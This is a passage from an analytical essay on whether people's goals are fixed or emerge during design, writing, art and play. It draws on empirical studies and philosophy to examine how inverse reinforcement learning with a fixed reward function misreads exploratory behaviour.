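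A designer may also start with a solution, such as a shape they like, and then work out what problem it solves. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, looked for this in the protocols of the same nine designers. They sorted each designer's statements into eight activities, such as gathering data, identifying requirements and generating partial solutions, and classified the designers' strategies by the proportion of statements in each activity.

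Problem-driven designers concentrated on defining the task and used only the information they needed for that. Solution-driven designers left the task loosely defined and spent more of their time generating ideas, sometimes reframing the task to suit a promising idea. Two designers relied mostly on what they already knew, and one spent much of the session gathering information. The table gives each group's average score out of 10.

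| Strategy | Designers | Creativity | Overall quality | Requirements identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-driven | 3 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 36 |
| Solution-driven | 3 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 41 |
| Knowledge-driven | 2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 37 |
| Information-driven | 1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 46 |

The solution-driven designers scored higher for creativity than the problem-driven designers but lower for overall quality. Each group had only three people, though, so one person can decide the result. The solution-driven group included the designers with the highest and lowest creativity scores, designers 3 and 7 respectively. Without designer 3, its average creativity score would be 5.0, slightly below the problem-driven group's.

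The number of requirements that designers identified is more relevant to how goals form. Kruger and Cross expected solution-driven designers to identify few requirements, since these designers spent little time defining the task, but they identified more than the problem-driven designers did. Kruger and Cross suggest that the solution-driven designers came across new requirements while generating solutions, as the co-evolution model would predict. The difference of five is small, and Kruger and Cross do not report how much designers varied within each group. A new requirement is also not always a new goal. Someone who draws a tall bin and realises that it must not tip over probably wanted a stable bin all along.

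### Unexpected discoveries in an architect's sketches

A sketch usually contains more than the person drawing it intended. Suppose an architect designing a museum places two buildings on a plan, then notices that the unplanned gap between them would catch the afternoon sun and decides that the museum should have a courtyard. The architect did not have this goal before seeing the gap.

Suwa, Gero and Purcell (2000), in *Unexpected discoveries and S-invention of design requirements*, tested whether such discoveries lead designers to new requirements. They filmed a practising architect sketching a design for a museum for 45 minutes, and the architect explained afterwards what they had been thinking. The researchers divided this account into 340 segments and counted 608 occasions when the architect attended to a visual feature, such as a shape, a size or the distance between two things. Of these,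 173 (28.5 percent) were what the researchers call unexpected discoveries, in which the architect noticed something in an earlier part of the drawing that they had not intended when they drew it.

When a segment contained an unexpected discovery, the next segment tended, though not very strongly, to contain a new design goal. Suwa and colleagues left out goals that came from the architect's existing knowledge, since the sketch had not prompted those. Inventing a requirement also tended to lead the architect to notice more unexpected features. They found these connections in 52 percent of the design process.

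The order of events is consistent with the sketch having helped to produce the goals, but does not prove it. An architect working intensively on one part of a plan may notice more and set more goals there, without the noticing causing the goals. The result also comes from one architect in one session. It adds a possible source of new goals to the one in the litter-bin study. Designer 3 learned a fact from someone else, whereas this architect found something surprising in their own drawing.

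Suwa, Gero and Purcell (1998), in *The Roles of Sketches in Early Conceptual Design Processes*, had already analysed what appears to be the same session. The architect filled seven sheets. On the first two, the architect mostly drew and looked at the drawings, and seldom mentioned how people would use the museum or what it would be like to be there. The architect mentioned these things more often on the third sheet, while roughly arranging the site, and more often still on the next three. The architect had some purpose from the start, since the task specified an art museum, but this pattern suggests that the early drawings are a poor guide to what the architect wanted the museum to be like.

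### How writers' goals change

Writing an essay, like designing a litter bin, often begins with an assignment from someone else. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower gave writers a topic and an audience and asked them to think aloud for about an hour as they wrote. One assignment was to write about abortion, pro and con, for a Catholic weekly. Hayes and Flower then studied the recordings alongside the writers' notes and essays.

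The writers usually stated their main goals early on and broke them down into smaller ones. One writer, who had to discuss women's role for a hostile audience, considered whether to argue for something specific, such as the Equal Rights Amendment, or for equal rights in general. A few lines later, the writer decided to try conveying what it is like not to have certain rights. This kind of planning is common, and it fits a fixed goal quite well because the writer already has a broad purpose and is deciding how to carry it out.

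Other changes involved giving up a goal. A writer who had to discuss abortion for a hostile audience planned to argue that a woman should have the right to limit the size of her family. Halfway through the session, the writer dropped this argument because the audience would not share that view. Here, too, the broader purpose may have stayed the same, since the writer still wanted to reach the same readers and had realised that this argument would not help.

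A third writer is harder to explain in this way. The writer had separately decided to write about individual freedom, the impact of technology and attitudes towards scientific analysis. After considerable work, the writer saw how the three were related and grouped them under one heading, "the philosophical issue". The smaller goals came before the larger one, so the writer could not have derived them from it, unless the writer had been choosing topics to serve the larger goal without realising it.

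In 1981 Flower and Hayes mapped a network of goals that one writer built in four minutes. They argued that writers add smaller goals to a plan and sometimes form new top-level goals based on what they have learned by writing. If so, the early part of a draft can be evidence of a purpose that the writer has since replaced.

Hayes and Flower acknowledged that their model of writing had no mechanism for changing goals. The model consisted of planning, turning ideas into text, and reviewing, with a monitor that determined when a writer would switch from one to another. They assumed that a mechanism for changing goals would have to use information about failures, such as an idea that a writer could not put into words. That might explain why someone would drop an argument the audience would reject. It is less helpful for explaining the writer who combined three topics, who changed the plan after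 finding a connection, not after a failure.

### Discovery at the keyboard

Writers often say that they find out what they think by writing. Flower and Hayes attributed this to deliberate problem solving, in which a writer adapts ideas to suit the reader and comes to understand them better. David Galbraith proposed that writers also make discoveries while producing sentences. On this view, writers may assemble an idea as they write rather than retrieve it already finished, and each burst of words can prompt the next.

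Baaijen and Galbraith, in *Discovery Through Writing*, compared the two explanations in an experiment with 78 students at the University of Groningen. The students wrote an article for the university newspaper on whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good development. They first listed ideas for ten minutes. Then some spent five minutes making a structured outline, while others spent them writing one sentence that summed up their opinion. They all had half an hour to write the article, and rated how much they knew about the topic, from 1 to 7, before and after writing it.

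Baaijen and Galbraith logged every keystroke to see how the students wrote. They took longer pauses before a sentence, followed by few changes to it, as a sign of careful control. When students paused only briefly and revised the sentence as they went, the researchers took this as a sign of spontaneity. They also measured how far students wrote from beginning to end rather than moving around the text and reorganising it.

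Among students who had planned with a single sentence, the more spontaneous writers reported larger gains in understanding. Among those with an outline, however, spontaneous writing was associated with a fall in understanding. Students who reorganised their text more also tended to report larger gains, although the correlation was only 0.24. Students who reported larger gains did not reliably write better articles. Among students without an outline, two experienced writing tutors gave the best marks to those who reorganised the text but controlled each sentence carefully.

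Baaijen and Galbraith randomly assigned the two kinds of plan, but they did not randomly assign how spontaneously students wrote. Students who became absorbed in the topic may have both written more freely and learned more. The link between keystrokes and text quality also looks uncertain. *Early prediction of writing quality using keystroke logging* (2022) reports that the best classification model scored 0.57 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

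Understanding a topic better is also different from forming a new goal. A student could discover several reasons to worry about the internet while still trying to write the same article supporting the same opinion. The experiment measured the change in understanding with a single rating and did not measure whether the student's aim had changed. It therefore supports the idea that people form thoughts while writing, but provides only indirect evidence that they form goals.

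Galbraith's theory also allows for a fixed source of new ideas. He suggests that a writer's knowledge of a topic is a network of connections, which he calls the writer's disposition towards it. The disposition produces ideas when something prompts it, rather than storing them. A sentence can therefore surprise its writer and still express an outlook they had all along, much as someone can work out a new ranking of desk layouts from weights they already had.

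### Finding out when a goal began

A think-aloud protocol can show that a person had a goal by a certain time, but not that the goal was absent before then. When designer 4 said that the task included emptying the bins, the designer was already thinking of it that way, and may have been doing so a minute earlier. People do not mention everything they think, and they may be unable to describe a goal that they have only begun to form, so silence in the first ten minutes is weak evidence that someone had no goal.

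Thinking aloud can also change the work. Suwa and colleagues avoided think-aloud protocols because talking can interfere with perception, which they wanted to study. Baaijen and Galbraith point out that thinking aloud may disrupt writing or make it more explicit. If someone has to keep explaining what they are doing, they might settle on a purpose sooner than they would in silence. A protocol could then record a real goal that formed early partly because of the experiment.

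Asking people afterwards avoids the interruption but relies on memory. Suwa and colleagues played the architect a video of the session as a reminder, showing each hesitation and redrawn line. Even so, it can be hard to separate an intention from an accident. About ten minutes into the session, the architect drew a rectangle for the museum at half the size of the one for the car park. The architect recalled thinking that the building might be long and narrow, but Suwa and colleagues wrote that the shape "happened to become thin and narrow". Either the architect intended a narrow building before drawing it, or saw a narrow rectangle and accepted it. The video cannot show which, because the line on the paper would look the same in both cases.

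Hindsight creates a similar problem for researchers. Dorst and Cross observe that people can often identify when a key concept began to emerge only by looking back. A researcher who knows how a design turned out can search the transcript for an early remark that resembles it. If the design had turned out differently, the researcher might have dismissed that remark and picked another as the beginning.

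Coding a protocol also involves judgment. Suwa and colleagues divided the architect's report into 250 segments in 1998 and 340 in 2000. They started a new segment whenever what the architect intended or was thinking about changed, so the divisions depend on how they interpreted the architect's aims. This can affect a finding about which goals appear in the next segment, since finer divisions change what counts as next.

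Keystroke logs record the timing of every word without interrupting the writer, but they do not show what the writer was thinking during a pause. A long pause before a new paragraph might mean that the writer was changing the purpose of the article or trying to remember a name. Baaijen and Galbraith therefore recommend combining the logs with verbal protocols.

Researchers can date a goal more precisely if they control when people learn the facts it depends on. The litter-bin study did this to some extent, because the designers had to ask for information and the cameras recorded when they received it. Designer 3 must have formed the goal of changing how the toilets emptied after learning how they emptied and before starting to sketch the new container. The art students saw all 27 objects as soon as they came in, so a similar record of their session could not rule out that a student had the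 final picture in mind from the first minute and spent the next fifty minutes looking for a way to draw it.

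## Whether a broader goal was fixed all along

Goals that form during work often serve a broader goal, so one could object that only the sub-goals are new and the broader goal was fixed all along. Designer 3 could only want to change the train's toilets after learning how they worked, but had probably wanted to make the train better from the beginning. An art student who decided to draw a gearshift beside a prism had walked in intending to make a good drawing.

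If a broader goal was fixed all along, inverse reinforcement learning needs little change. The reward function $R$ would stay the same throughout the session, and only the value of actions, $Q$, would change as the person learned more. A commuter who hears about a traffic jam may take a side street without changing destination. Similarly, designer 3 may have started working on the toilets because new information raised the value of changing them.

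### Exploring in the service of a broader goal

Psychologists often describe goals as a hierarchy. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, treat choosing a goal as a value-based decision, much like choosing an action. Someone might decide to become a doctor partly because of the salary and the comforts it would buy. On this view, people adopt a new goal for the sake of something they already want.

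People can also explore on purpose. Flower and Hayes's writers sometimes made exploration a goal, then returned to a higher-level goal to review what they had found. An art student who spent 50 minutes handling objects may likewise have planned to look at everything before committing to a picture. An observer who considered only goals such as drawing the grapes would think the student's behaviour aimless, but it would make sense if the goal was to find the best subject in the room.

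### A stable taste for ideas

This objection would be stronger if researchers could measure the broader goal and use it to predict what people make. Lopez-Persem, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues came fairly close in *How Subjective Idea Valuation Energizes and Guides Creative Idea Generation* (2023). They gave 69 French speakers 62 cue words and asked for the first word that came to mind for each. They then repeated the cues and asked for an unusual but understandable association, allowing up to 20 seconds to think of each one.

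Afterwards, the participants rated 197 pairs of words, including many of their own answers. They rated how much they liked each pair as a creative answer, and later how original and how adequate (relevant and understandable) it was. When people were trying to be creative, an answer they liked one standard deviation more came about 0.15 standard deviations sooner. When they were giving the first word that came to mind, the answers they liked more came slightly later.

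Lopez-Persem and colleagues compared twelve formulas for predicting how much a person would like an idea. The best was

$$L = \left(\alpha O^{\delta} + (1-\alpha)A^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}$$

Here $L$ is liking, $O$ is originality, $A$ is adequacy, and $\alpha$ is the weight a person gives to originality. The parameter $\delta$ measures how they feel about ideas that are strong in one respect and weak in the other. When $\delta$ is 1, liking is a weighted average of originality and adequacy. The lower $\delta$ is, the less they like such lopsided ideas. The averages were 0.43 for $\alpha$ and 0.62 for $\delta$, so people gave adequacy somewhat more weight and preferred balanced ideas. With those values, an idea that scores 20 for originality and 100 for adequacy has a predicted liking of 60, compared with a weighted average of about 66.

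People who gave more weight to originality also produced rarer associations, though this difference was only just significant in a one-sided test. The researchers then built a model that wandered through a network of associated words and chose an answer from those it had visited. They developed it on data from 46 participants and tested it on the other 23. People who took longer to answer tended to have simulated answers that came later in the model's search, with a correlation of 0.72. People who gave more common answers also tended to have more common simulated answers, with a correlation of 0.53. The paper describes these correlations as covering all participants, but the reported p-values match a sample of 23. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about 0.15 to 0.77.

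To test whether the same taste influences more than words, Battistello, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking*, asked 73 people to produce word associations, unusual uses for objects (such as a knife as a mirror) and drawings that completed an abstract shape. The researchers compared 13 versions of the formula, which differed in whether a person's $\alpha$ and $\delta$ could vary between the three tasks. The version that kept each person's $\alpha$ and $\delta$ the same across tasks explained the ratings best, after a penalty for extra parameters. In all three tasks, people also started sooner on the ideas they later said they liked.

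These studies support the objection, because a person's taste seems to be similar across quite different materials. However, both teams measured taste after people had produced their ideas. Someone may like an answer partly because it came easily, which would also link liking to speed. Battistello and colleagues fitted the formula to all three tasks together, so they did not test whether a formula fitted to ratings of words and uses alone could predict ratings of drawings.

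The instructions also gave participants much of their goal. Participants rated how much they liked each idea as a creative answer, and Battistello and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings partly reflect the aim of being original and adequate. In the drawing task, people had at most a minute and could not erase anything. The researchers wanted people to think before they drew, but these limits also left little room for the kind of revision that many of the art students spent most of an hour doing.

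### What a broad taste leaves open

Even a stable taste may not determine which goal a person ends up with. Lopez-Persem and colleagues tried several rules for how their model moved from word to word, including one that favoured words the person was expected to like. The rule that followed common associations was the most likely to reach people's actual answers. Taste helped explain which idea people selected, but the researchers found no sign that it guided which ideas occurred to them. Two people with identical tastes could make different things because they thought of different ideas.

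The formula also needs a rating for adequacy, and an idea can only be adequate for some purpose. Suppose designer 3 rates a container that sucks in and compresses all the train's litter at 80 for originality. While the task is to design a small bin, the container's adequacy might be only 20. Once the designer has decided to change how the whole train gets rid of waste, it might be 80. With the average values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$, the predicted liking rises from 42 to 80. The designer's taste hasn't changed, but taste cannot explain the change of purpose because the formula takes the purpose as given.

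The goal "make a good drawing" is even less specific. The 27 objects in the studio form 351 possible pairs, many of which could make a good drawing. If the reward function gives the same reward to every good drawing, the Boltzmann model makes them all equally likely. The broad goal predicts that a student will draw something, and perhaps that they will erase a weak attempt and start again, but not that they will draw a gearshift and a prism.

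Someone who thinks the goal was fixed could reply that each student has a richer idea of a good drawing than the phrase suggests. One student may care about contrasts of texture and another about empty space. This is reasonable, but it replaces a goal that everyone in the room shared with personal goals that nobody has yet identified. A student's intention to make a good drawing is not evidence of a more specific personal goal.

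An observer can also easily add a goal afterwards to fit the behaviour. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which children fetched objects efficiently when simply asked to get them, but added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor, when asked to do it playfully. The extra steps make sense if the children also wanted to have fun. But almost any pattern could be fun, so this goal doesn't explain why a child followed one pattern and not another. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that theories of goal selection can become somewhat circular, because people choose goals for their value and the goals then affect what they find valuable.

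### Deciding what counts as success

The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people can reason about what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. Richardson thinks people often reason about such ends by specifying them, which means replacing a vague end with a more definite one. Anything that satisfies the new end must also satisfy the old one, and the new end must add something relevant about what to do, such as how, when or for whom to do it.

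Finding a means to a goal is different from deciding what the goal is. A sharper pencil may help someone make a good drawing, but it is not part of what makes the drawing good, and another pencil would work as well. A student who decides that the drawing should show cold steel against soft fruit has decided what will count as success. A skilful drawing of the antique book would have satisfied the original aim, but it does not satisfy the new one.

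Offering a substitute can help to show whether someone has formed a new goal or is still pursuing a broader one they had all along. Suppose an architect has decided that a museum should have a courtyard, and a colleague proposes a design without one that is just as pleasant, practical and cheap. If the architect is happy to switch, the courtyard was probably a means to those qualities. If the architect still wants the courtyard and can explain what the museum would lose without it, it has probably become part of the goal. The test is imperfect, since people can also refuse to switch because they have already put a lot of work into an idea.

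The objection is right that the broader goal remains after someone specifies it, but the person's earlier wants may not have settled how to specify it. Richardson thinks that a good specification should fit and support the person's other ends. If only one version of the drawing fits everything the student cares about, the student is working out a goal that their existing ends already implied. If several versions fit equally well, those ends do not determine which one to pursue, and the student has to decide what to want.

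### Acting before the goal is settled

Herbert Simon, an economist and early artificial intelligence researcher, went further in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (third edition, 1996), where he discussed designing without final goals. He compared long projects, such as planning a city, to painting in oils. Each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas, and the new pattern can suggest new goals to the painter. On this account, one use of a goal is to prompt actions that lead to further goals. Chua (2015), in *Design Without Final Goals*, reads Simon as welcoming the unintended consequences of a design because designers can adopt them as new final goals.

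Simon thought that people could search with little more than a general sense of what is interesting. A defender of the fixed goal might therefore say that the painter's broader goal was to paint something interesting. That goal explains why the painter kept looking, but the painter would have been pursuing it whether the canvas ended up as a harbour or a portrait, so it is little help in predicting what the painter would stop at.

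In *The Technology of Foolishness*, the organisational theorist James March says the usual view of choice rests on an article of faith he calls the "preexistence of purpose", the belief that people begin with goals, choose according to them and can explain their actions only by referring to them. March argues that people also find their goals by acting. He recommends treating goals as hypotheses and making room for play, in which people temporarily relax their usual rules to try out others. A manager might run a small project without a good reason for it, then decide from the experience whether the project was worth wanting.

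March often wrote about discovering goals, which could mean either that the manager found out they had always cared about this kind of work or that they came to care about it by doing it. March's advice makes sense in both cases, so it counts against the assumption that people know their goals before they act, but it does not show that they lacked those goals beforehand.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. The student cannot yet hear most of what makes the music worth loving, and may need some other incentive to sit through a symphony. Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person already understands the value of what they are pursuing.

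A fixed reward function has trouble explaining both why this student chose the class and why they need an incentive to keep listening. If it values the music as a music lover would, the student should not need the incentive. If it includes only what the student can already appreciate, such as a good grade, the student should have picked an easier class. Adding a reward for becoming a music lover would give the student a genuine broader goal, which they could state on the first day. But it would not predict which composer they will come to love or what they will listen for, because they have to learn that from a teacher and from the music itself.

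Callard's account also gives a reason not to treat every new goal as an invention. The music may have been worth loving before the student enrolled, and only the student's caring about it is new. But her account does not cover every emerging goal. The music student is trying to change what they value, whereas designer 3 was trying to design a litter bin and had not set out to care about toilets.

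### A reward function that fits anything

One can formally defend a fixed goal against all of these examples by letting the reward depend on the whole history so far, not only on the present state and action. Any behaviour will then fit some fixed reward function.

To prove this, let $h$ be the history up to a choice, and let $\pi(h)$ be the action the person takes after it. Define

$$R(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

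Following $\pi$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, which is the maximum. Departing from $\pi$ gives a reward of 0 at that step, and later steps can't make up the loss, so $\pi$ is the best policy.

If the person at the desk moves the monitor to the window, then to the wall, then back to the window, this reward function gives a reward of 1 for each move as they make it. It would have given the same reward for the opposite moves if the person had made those instead. The function never changes, so in a technical sense the person had a fixed goal from the start. This is still true if the observer allows for random slips. Under the Boltzmann model, an observer can choose rewards over histories to reproduce any set of probabilities, as long as every action has some chance of occurring.

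Nobody can write this reward function down without already knowing what the person will do. Suppose there are three possible actions at each of ten steps, and each action has only one possible result. There are then 59,049 possible sequences of actions. Each is the best sequence under some reward function, so a theory that allows any reward function rules out none of them.

Watching the person for longer does not help either. Each history is longer than the last, so none occurs twice, and the reward for an action after one history need not be related to the reward after another. An observer who considers all these reward functions equally likely will give each of the three actions a probability of one third at the first step, and will still do so after nine steps.

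Reward functions that depend on the past can still help predict behaviour. Someone may dislike eating the same dinner two nights running, so tonight's reward depends on what they ate yesterday. An observer can state this rule in advance and use it to predict that a person who had soup on Monday will avoid it on Tuesday. The rule is informative because it depends on only one fact about the past and treats all soup dinners alike.

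With restrictions of this kind, a fixed reward function makes predictions that can turn out to be false. Suppose the reward depends only on the present layout of the desk and the next move. If the layout is the same at ten o'clock and at eleven, moving the monitor away from the window cannot be the single best action at ten and leaving it by the window the single best action at eleven. An observer who sees the person do both has to explain the difference in some other way, such as a mistake, something the person learned or a new goal. The observer could keep the fixed goal by adding the time and all earlier moves to the state, but would then give up the prediction that the same layout has the same best action.

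Much the same applies to the description "They wanted to satisfy whatever goals they would come to have." It sounds like a fixed goal and is true of nearly everyone, but an observer can't use it to work out what someone wants without first learning that by other means.

### A standard for accepting a broader goal

A fixed broader goal explains someone's behaviour only if the person or an observer can state it before the new work begins and it predicts choices with new materials. An observer could estimate the goal from earlier work, even if the person can't describe it.

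Researchers could apply this standard to the art students. Some weeks before the session, they could ask each student to rate photographs of still lifes made from other objects, and use the ratings to estimate how much the student cares about features such as texture and empty space. They could then predict which of the 27 objects the student would choose and how the student would arrange them. Battistello and colleagues could run a similar test on their existing data. They could estimate each person's $\alpha$ and $\delta$ from words and object uses alone, then predict how much the person would like each drawing.

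The prediction has to be more accurate than one based only on the task. The task alone was enough to predict the idea about newspapers that the nine designers shared. For the art students, researchers could check whether a student's own ratings predict the final drawing better than another student's ratings do. If they do not, the ratings may only reflect what most art students like.

Failing this test would not prove that the goal emerged, because a student may have a lasting taste that photographs would not reveal, such as a taste for objects that feel heavy in the hand. Passing it would not rule out an emerging goal either, because a prediction can succeed at one level of detail and fail at another. Ratings from three weeks earlier might correctly predict that a student will choose objects with contrasting textures, but not that the drawing will be about a machine part among things that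 rot. In that case the student's taste for contrast was fixed, and knowing about it would be enough for someone choosing which objects to put in the room, but someone asked to finish the drawing would need to know what the student had decided it was about.

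## What a fixed-reward method infers from exploratory work

Inverse reinforcement learning will fit a reward function to exploratory work whether or not the person started with a goal. That function can look reasonable and still be wrong, at every stage, about what the person wanted. An example small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

### Twenty tiles

Someone with no plan is laying 20 tiles on a table, each either red or blue. Five of the first ten are red, and three of those happen to touch. The person likes the look of this cluster, and nine of the next ten tiles are red.

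An observer wants to infer how much this person prefers red. If each tile is a separate choice between the two colours, the Boltzmann model reduces to

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the scaled preference for red, which is $\beta$ times the amount by which the reward for red exceeds the reward for blue. We can infer only this product from the tiles, so a strong preference followed carelessly looks the same as a weak one followed reliably. When $\theta$ is 0, the two colours are equally likely.

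With one fixed reward, the best-fitting $\theta$ makes the probability of red equal to the overall share of red tiles, 14 out of 20. This gives $\theta = \ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ and a probability of 0.7 that the next tile will be red. An observer that fits each half separately gets $\theta = 0$ for the first half and $\theta = \ln 9 = 2.20$ for the second, so it gives the next tile a 0.9 probability of being red.

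The usual way to compare the two is by log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole record. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

$$14\ln 0.7 + 6\ln 0.3 \approx -12.2$$

$$10\ln 0.5 + 9\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1 \approx -10.2$$

The record is therefore nearly eight times as probable with two preferences as with one. But a model with more adjustable numbers can always fit at least as well, even if the preference never changed, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra numbers. One standard penalty, the Akaike information criterion, amounts to subtracting 1 from the log-likelihood for each number the observer fits.

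| | One fixed reward | Separate rewards for each half |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled preference for red | 0.85 | 0, then 2.20 |
| Probability that the next tile is red | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Log-likelihood | −12.2 | −10.2 |
| After the charge, if the observer knew where to split | −13.2 | −12.2 |
| After the charge, if the observer chose the split to fit | −13.2 | −13.2 |

The model with two preferences still scores better if the observer split the record where it did because it saw the cluster form there. If it instead tried every possible split and kept the best, the position of the split counts as a third fitted number, and the advantage disappears. With that third number included, the Bayesian information criterion, a stricter penalty that subtracts about 1.5 per number for a record of this length, would favour the single reward. Twenty tiles are not much evidence, because if someone with a steady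 taste laid 14 red and 6 blue tiles in random order, at least nine of the red ones would fall in the second half about 7 percent of the time.

Even with a much longer record, the observer could not tell whether the person created a taste for red or discovered one. The person may always have been disposed to like a mass of red and found this out when they saw the cluster, or they may have acquired that disposition only when they saw it. In both cases $\theta$ goes from 0 to 2.20, so the log-likelihood is the same. They may instead have always liked large patches of any one colour, and would have carried on in blue if three blue tiles had touched. A fixed reward could express that taste, but only if the observer's description of the table included patches as well as the colour of the next tile.

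### What goes wrong when the observer assumes one goal

The simplest error is averaging over the two stages. The estimate of 0.7 does not describe the person at either stage, since they chose red half the time at first and nine times out of ten later. The estimate also depends on how long they explored. If they had laid 30 tiles evenly before the cluster formed, followed by the same nine red and one blue, the share of red would be 24 out of 40 and $\theta$ would fall to 0.41. Someone who explores for longer before settling on red will therefore seem to care less about red than someone who settles quickly.

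*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a similar problem with an agent that repeats a circuit, visiting several places in turn and returning to its starting point. This behaviour is hard to explain with one reward for each place, because the agent keeps leaving places it has just made an effort to reach. A single reward function can reproduce the circuit only with many separate rewards for particular actions in particular places. Methods that split behaviour into phases can avoid this if they split it correctly.

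Abandoned drafts mislead the observer more than even-handed exploration does. Suppose the observer considers only two goals, a design with 90 percent red tiles and one with 90 percent blue. Each blue tile multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 9, and each red tile divides them by 9. If the person lays eight blue tiles and two red ones, dislikes the result, clears the table and starts again in red, the observer begins the second attempt with odds of 531,441 to 1 in favour of blue. The person has to lay six red tiles in a row to bring the odds back to even. Until then, an assistant relying on this observer would hand over blue tiles.

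The observer should not ignore abandoned drafts, though, because people sometimes give up on ideas they like, as designer 4 did when time was short. Clearing the table is also informative, but only if the record includes it and the observer's model gives it a meaning.

An observer may also treat the finished work as the target from the outset. If the final table is mostly red, the observer may conclude that the person was aiming for red from the first tile and that the five blue tiles among the first ten were mistakes. But someone who picks red 90 percent of the time is about 165 times less likely to produce those ten tiles than someone who picks either colour equally often. The observer can make the record less surprising by lowering $\beta$, which amounts to deciding that the person is careless. An assistant might then start "correcting" the next person's early blue tiles and prevent the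 kind of accident that led to the design.

An observer who fits a fixed reward to all 20 tile choices averages the taste for red over time, and so underestimates how strong it is at the end. If the observer instead fits the reward only to the finished work and assumes the same taste was there from the start, the early taste for red is overestimated.

Exploration is also easy to misread. The first ten tiles give a $\theta$ of 0, which could mean that the person did not care about colour, that they chose at random, or that they cared a great deal about finding a good design and were trying both colours to find one. If the observer's candidates include a reward for changing colour, it may infer a taste for variety instead. If the person switched colour at seven of the nine opportunities in those ten tiles, the scaled preference for switching would be $\ln(7/2) = 1.25$, and the observer would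 expect the alternation to continue even after the person had seen enough of both colours.

### What players of a combination game try to make

People who are exploring often have aims that an observer could detect by looking for them. In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. For example, fire and earth make lava. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, or about 1.3 percent. Players receive no outside reward, yet some make thousands of attempts.

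Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. They compared two accounts of how people decide what to try. On the first, people favour elements they have seldom used, because they are uncertain about them. Each element $e$ has the score

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

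where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is the number of times the player has used that element. An element the player has used nine times scores about a third as much as one they have never used.

The second account is empowerment, which here means favouring combinations whose results can make many further elements. For example, clay and life make a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while space and life make an alien, which leads to only one. Players cannot see these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on parts of the game to estimate what players would expect from the meanings of the elements' names.

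Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative. Empowerment and uncertainty both helped predict the choice, with regression coefficients of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. Players were also more likely to continue after making elements that opened up many others. Success alone made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop soon after a successful attempt.

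The researchers then made two smaller versions of the game, in which they paid people for finding new elements. In the first, 97 people played with ordinary names and pictures, and in the second, 98 people played with the same combinations but with scrambled pictures and names like "Fold" and "Vode". The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second, while the coefficient for uncertainty was 0.09 in both. So players appear to have used their knowledge of the world to guess which elements would be useful, and to have been unable to do this when the names meant nothing.

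Some of the effect of empowerment comes from players preferring combinations they expect to work. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures, a separate measure of empowerment based on the game's actual rules still had an effect, but its coefficient was only 0.08. They also could not fully distinguish exploration guided by uncertainty from random exploration, so some of the behaviour may have been noise.

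This study is good evidence against treating all exploration as noise, but it does not show that players' goals changed. A fixed reward of one point for every new element would also make a human valuable, because it leads to so many others. An observer that considers only finished products as possible goals would see someone make a human and infer that they wanted a human, when they may have wanted the 83 elements it leads to. Brändle and colleagues suggest that players may also set themselves particular goals, such as making a solar cell or chicken soup, but they did not test this.

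### Children who take the long way round

Play is harder to fit into a standard reward function, because people at play often make a task more difficult than necessary. Chu and Schulz (2023) studied this in *Not Playing by the Rules*, using experiments much like those Molinaro and Collins describe. In one, 38 four- and five-year-olds each fetched something twice, once to help the experimenter and once as part of a game. To get a pencil, they could take one from a cup or reach for one stuck high on a wall. To get stickers, they could walk straight to the box or follow a winding path of dots on the carpet.

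When helping, 31 of the 38 children (82 percent) did it the easy way, but 25 of them (66 percent) did it the hard way when playing. The difference was clearest for the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took a detour or moved awkwardly when playing and none of 19 did so when helping. For the pencils, 13 of 19 did so when playing and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could be due to chance.

The children's actions still followed a pattern. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who did not run directly to the stickers kept to the path. One child went around the path five times, and once took the stickers and put them back in the box before going around again.

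Chu and Schulz found something similar when children had to search. A ball could be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve on the other, or a musical button could be on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. Children first searched because they needed the ball or the music for another toy, and then played hide-and-seek with the other materials. In the first group of 40 four- and five-year-olds, 23 percent chose the larger set when they needed the object and 60 percent chose it in the game. In a second group of 40, the figures were 25 and 75 percent. Most of the children who chose the larger set in the game knew that the smaller one would be easier to search. Three-year-olds tended to choose the larger set in both situations, perhaps because they did not yet understand this.

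An observer that assumed the children wanted only the stickers would have to explain the detours with a low $\beta$. But children with a low $\beta$ would have wandered, and these children followed the path closely. A better explanation is that they gave themselves a rule and kept to it efficiently. The specific goal was new, as with the art students' gearshift and prism, but the children may still have had a lasting taste for turning easy tasks into challenges. The researchers had also put the dots there to invite this kind of play. Chu and Schulz note that they had no direct access to what the children found rewarding.

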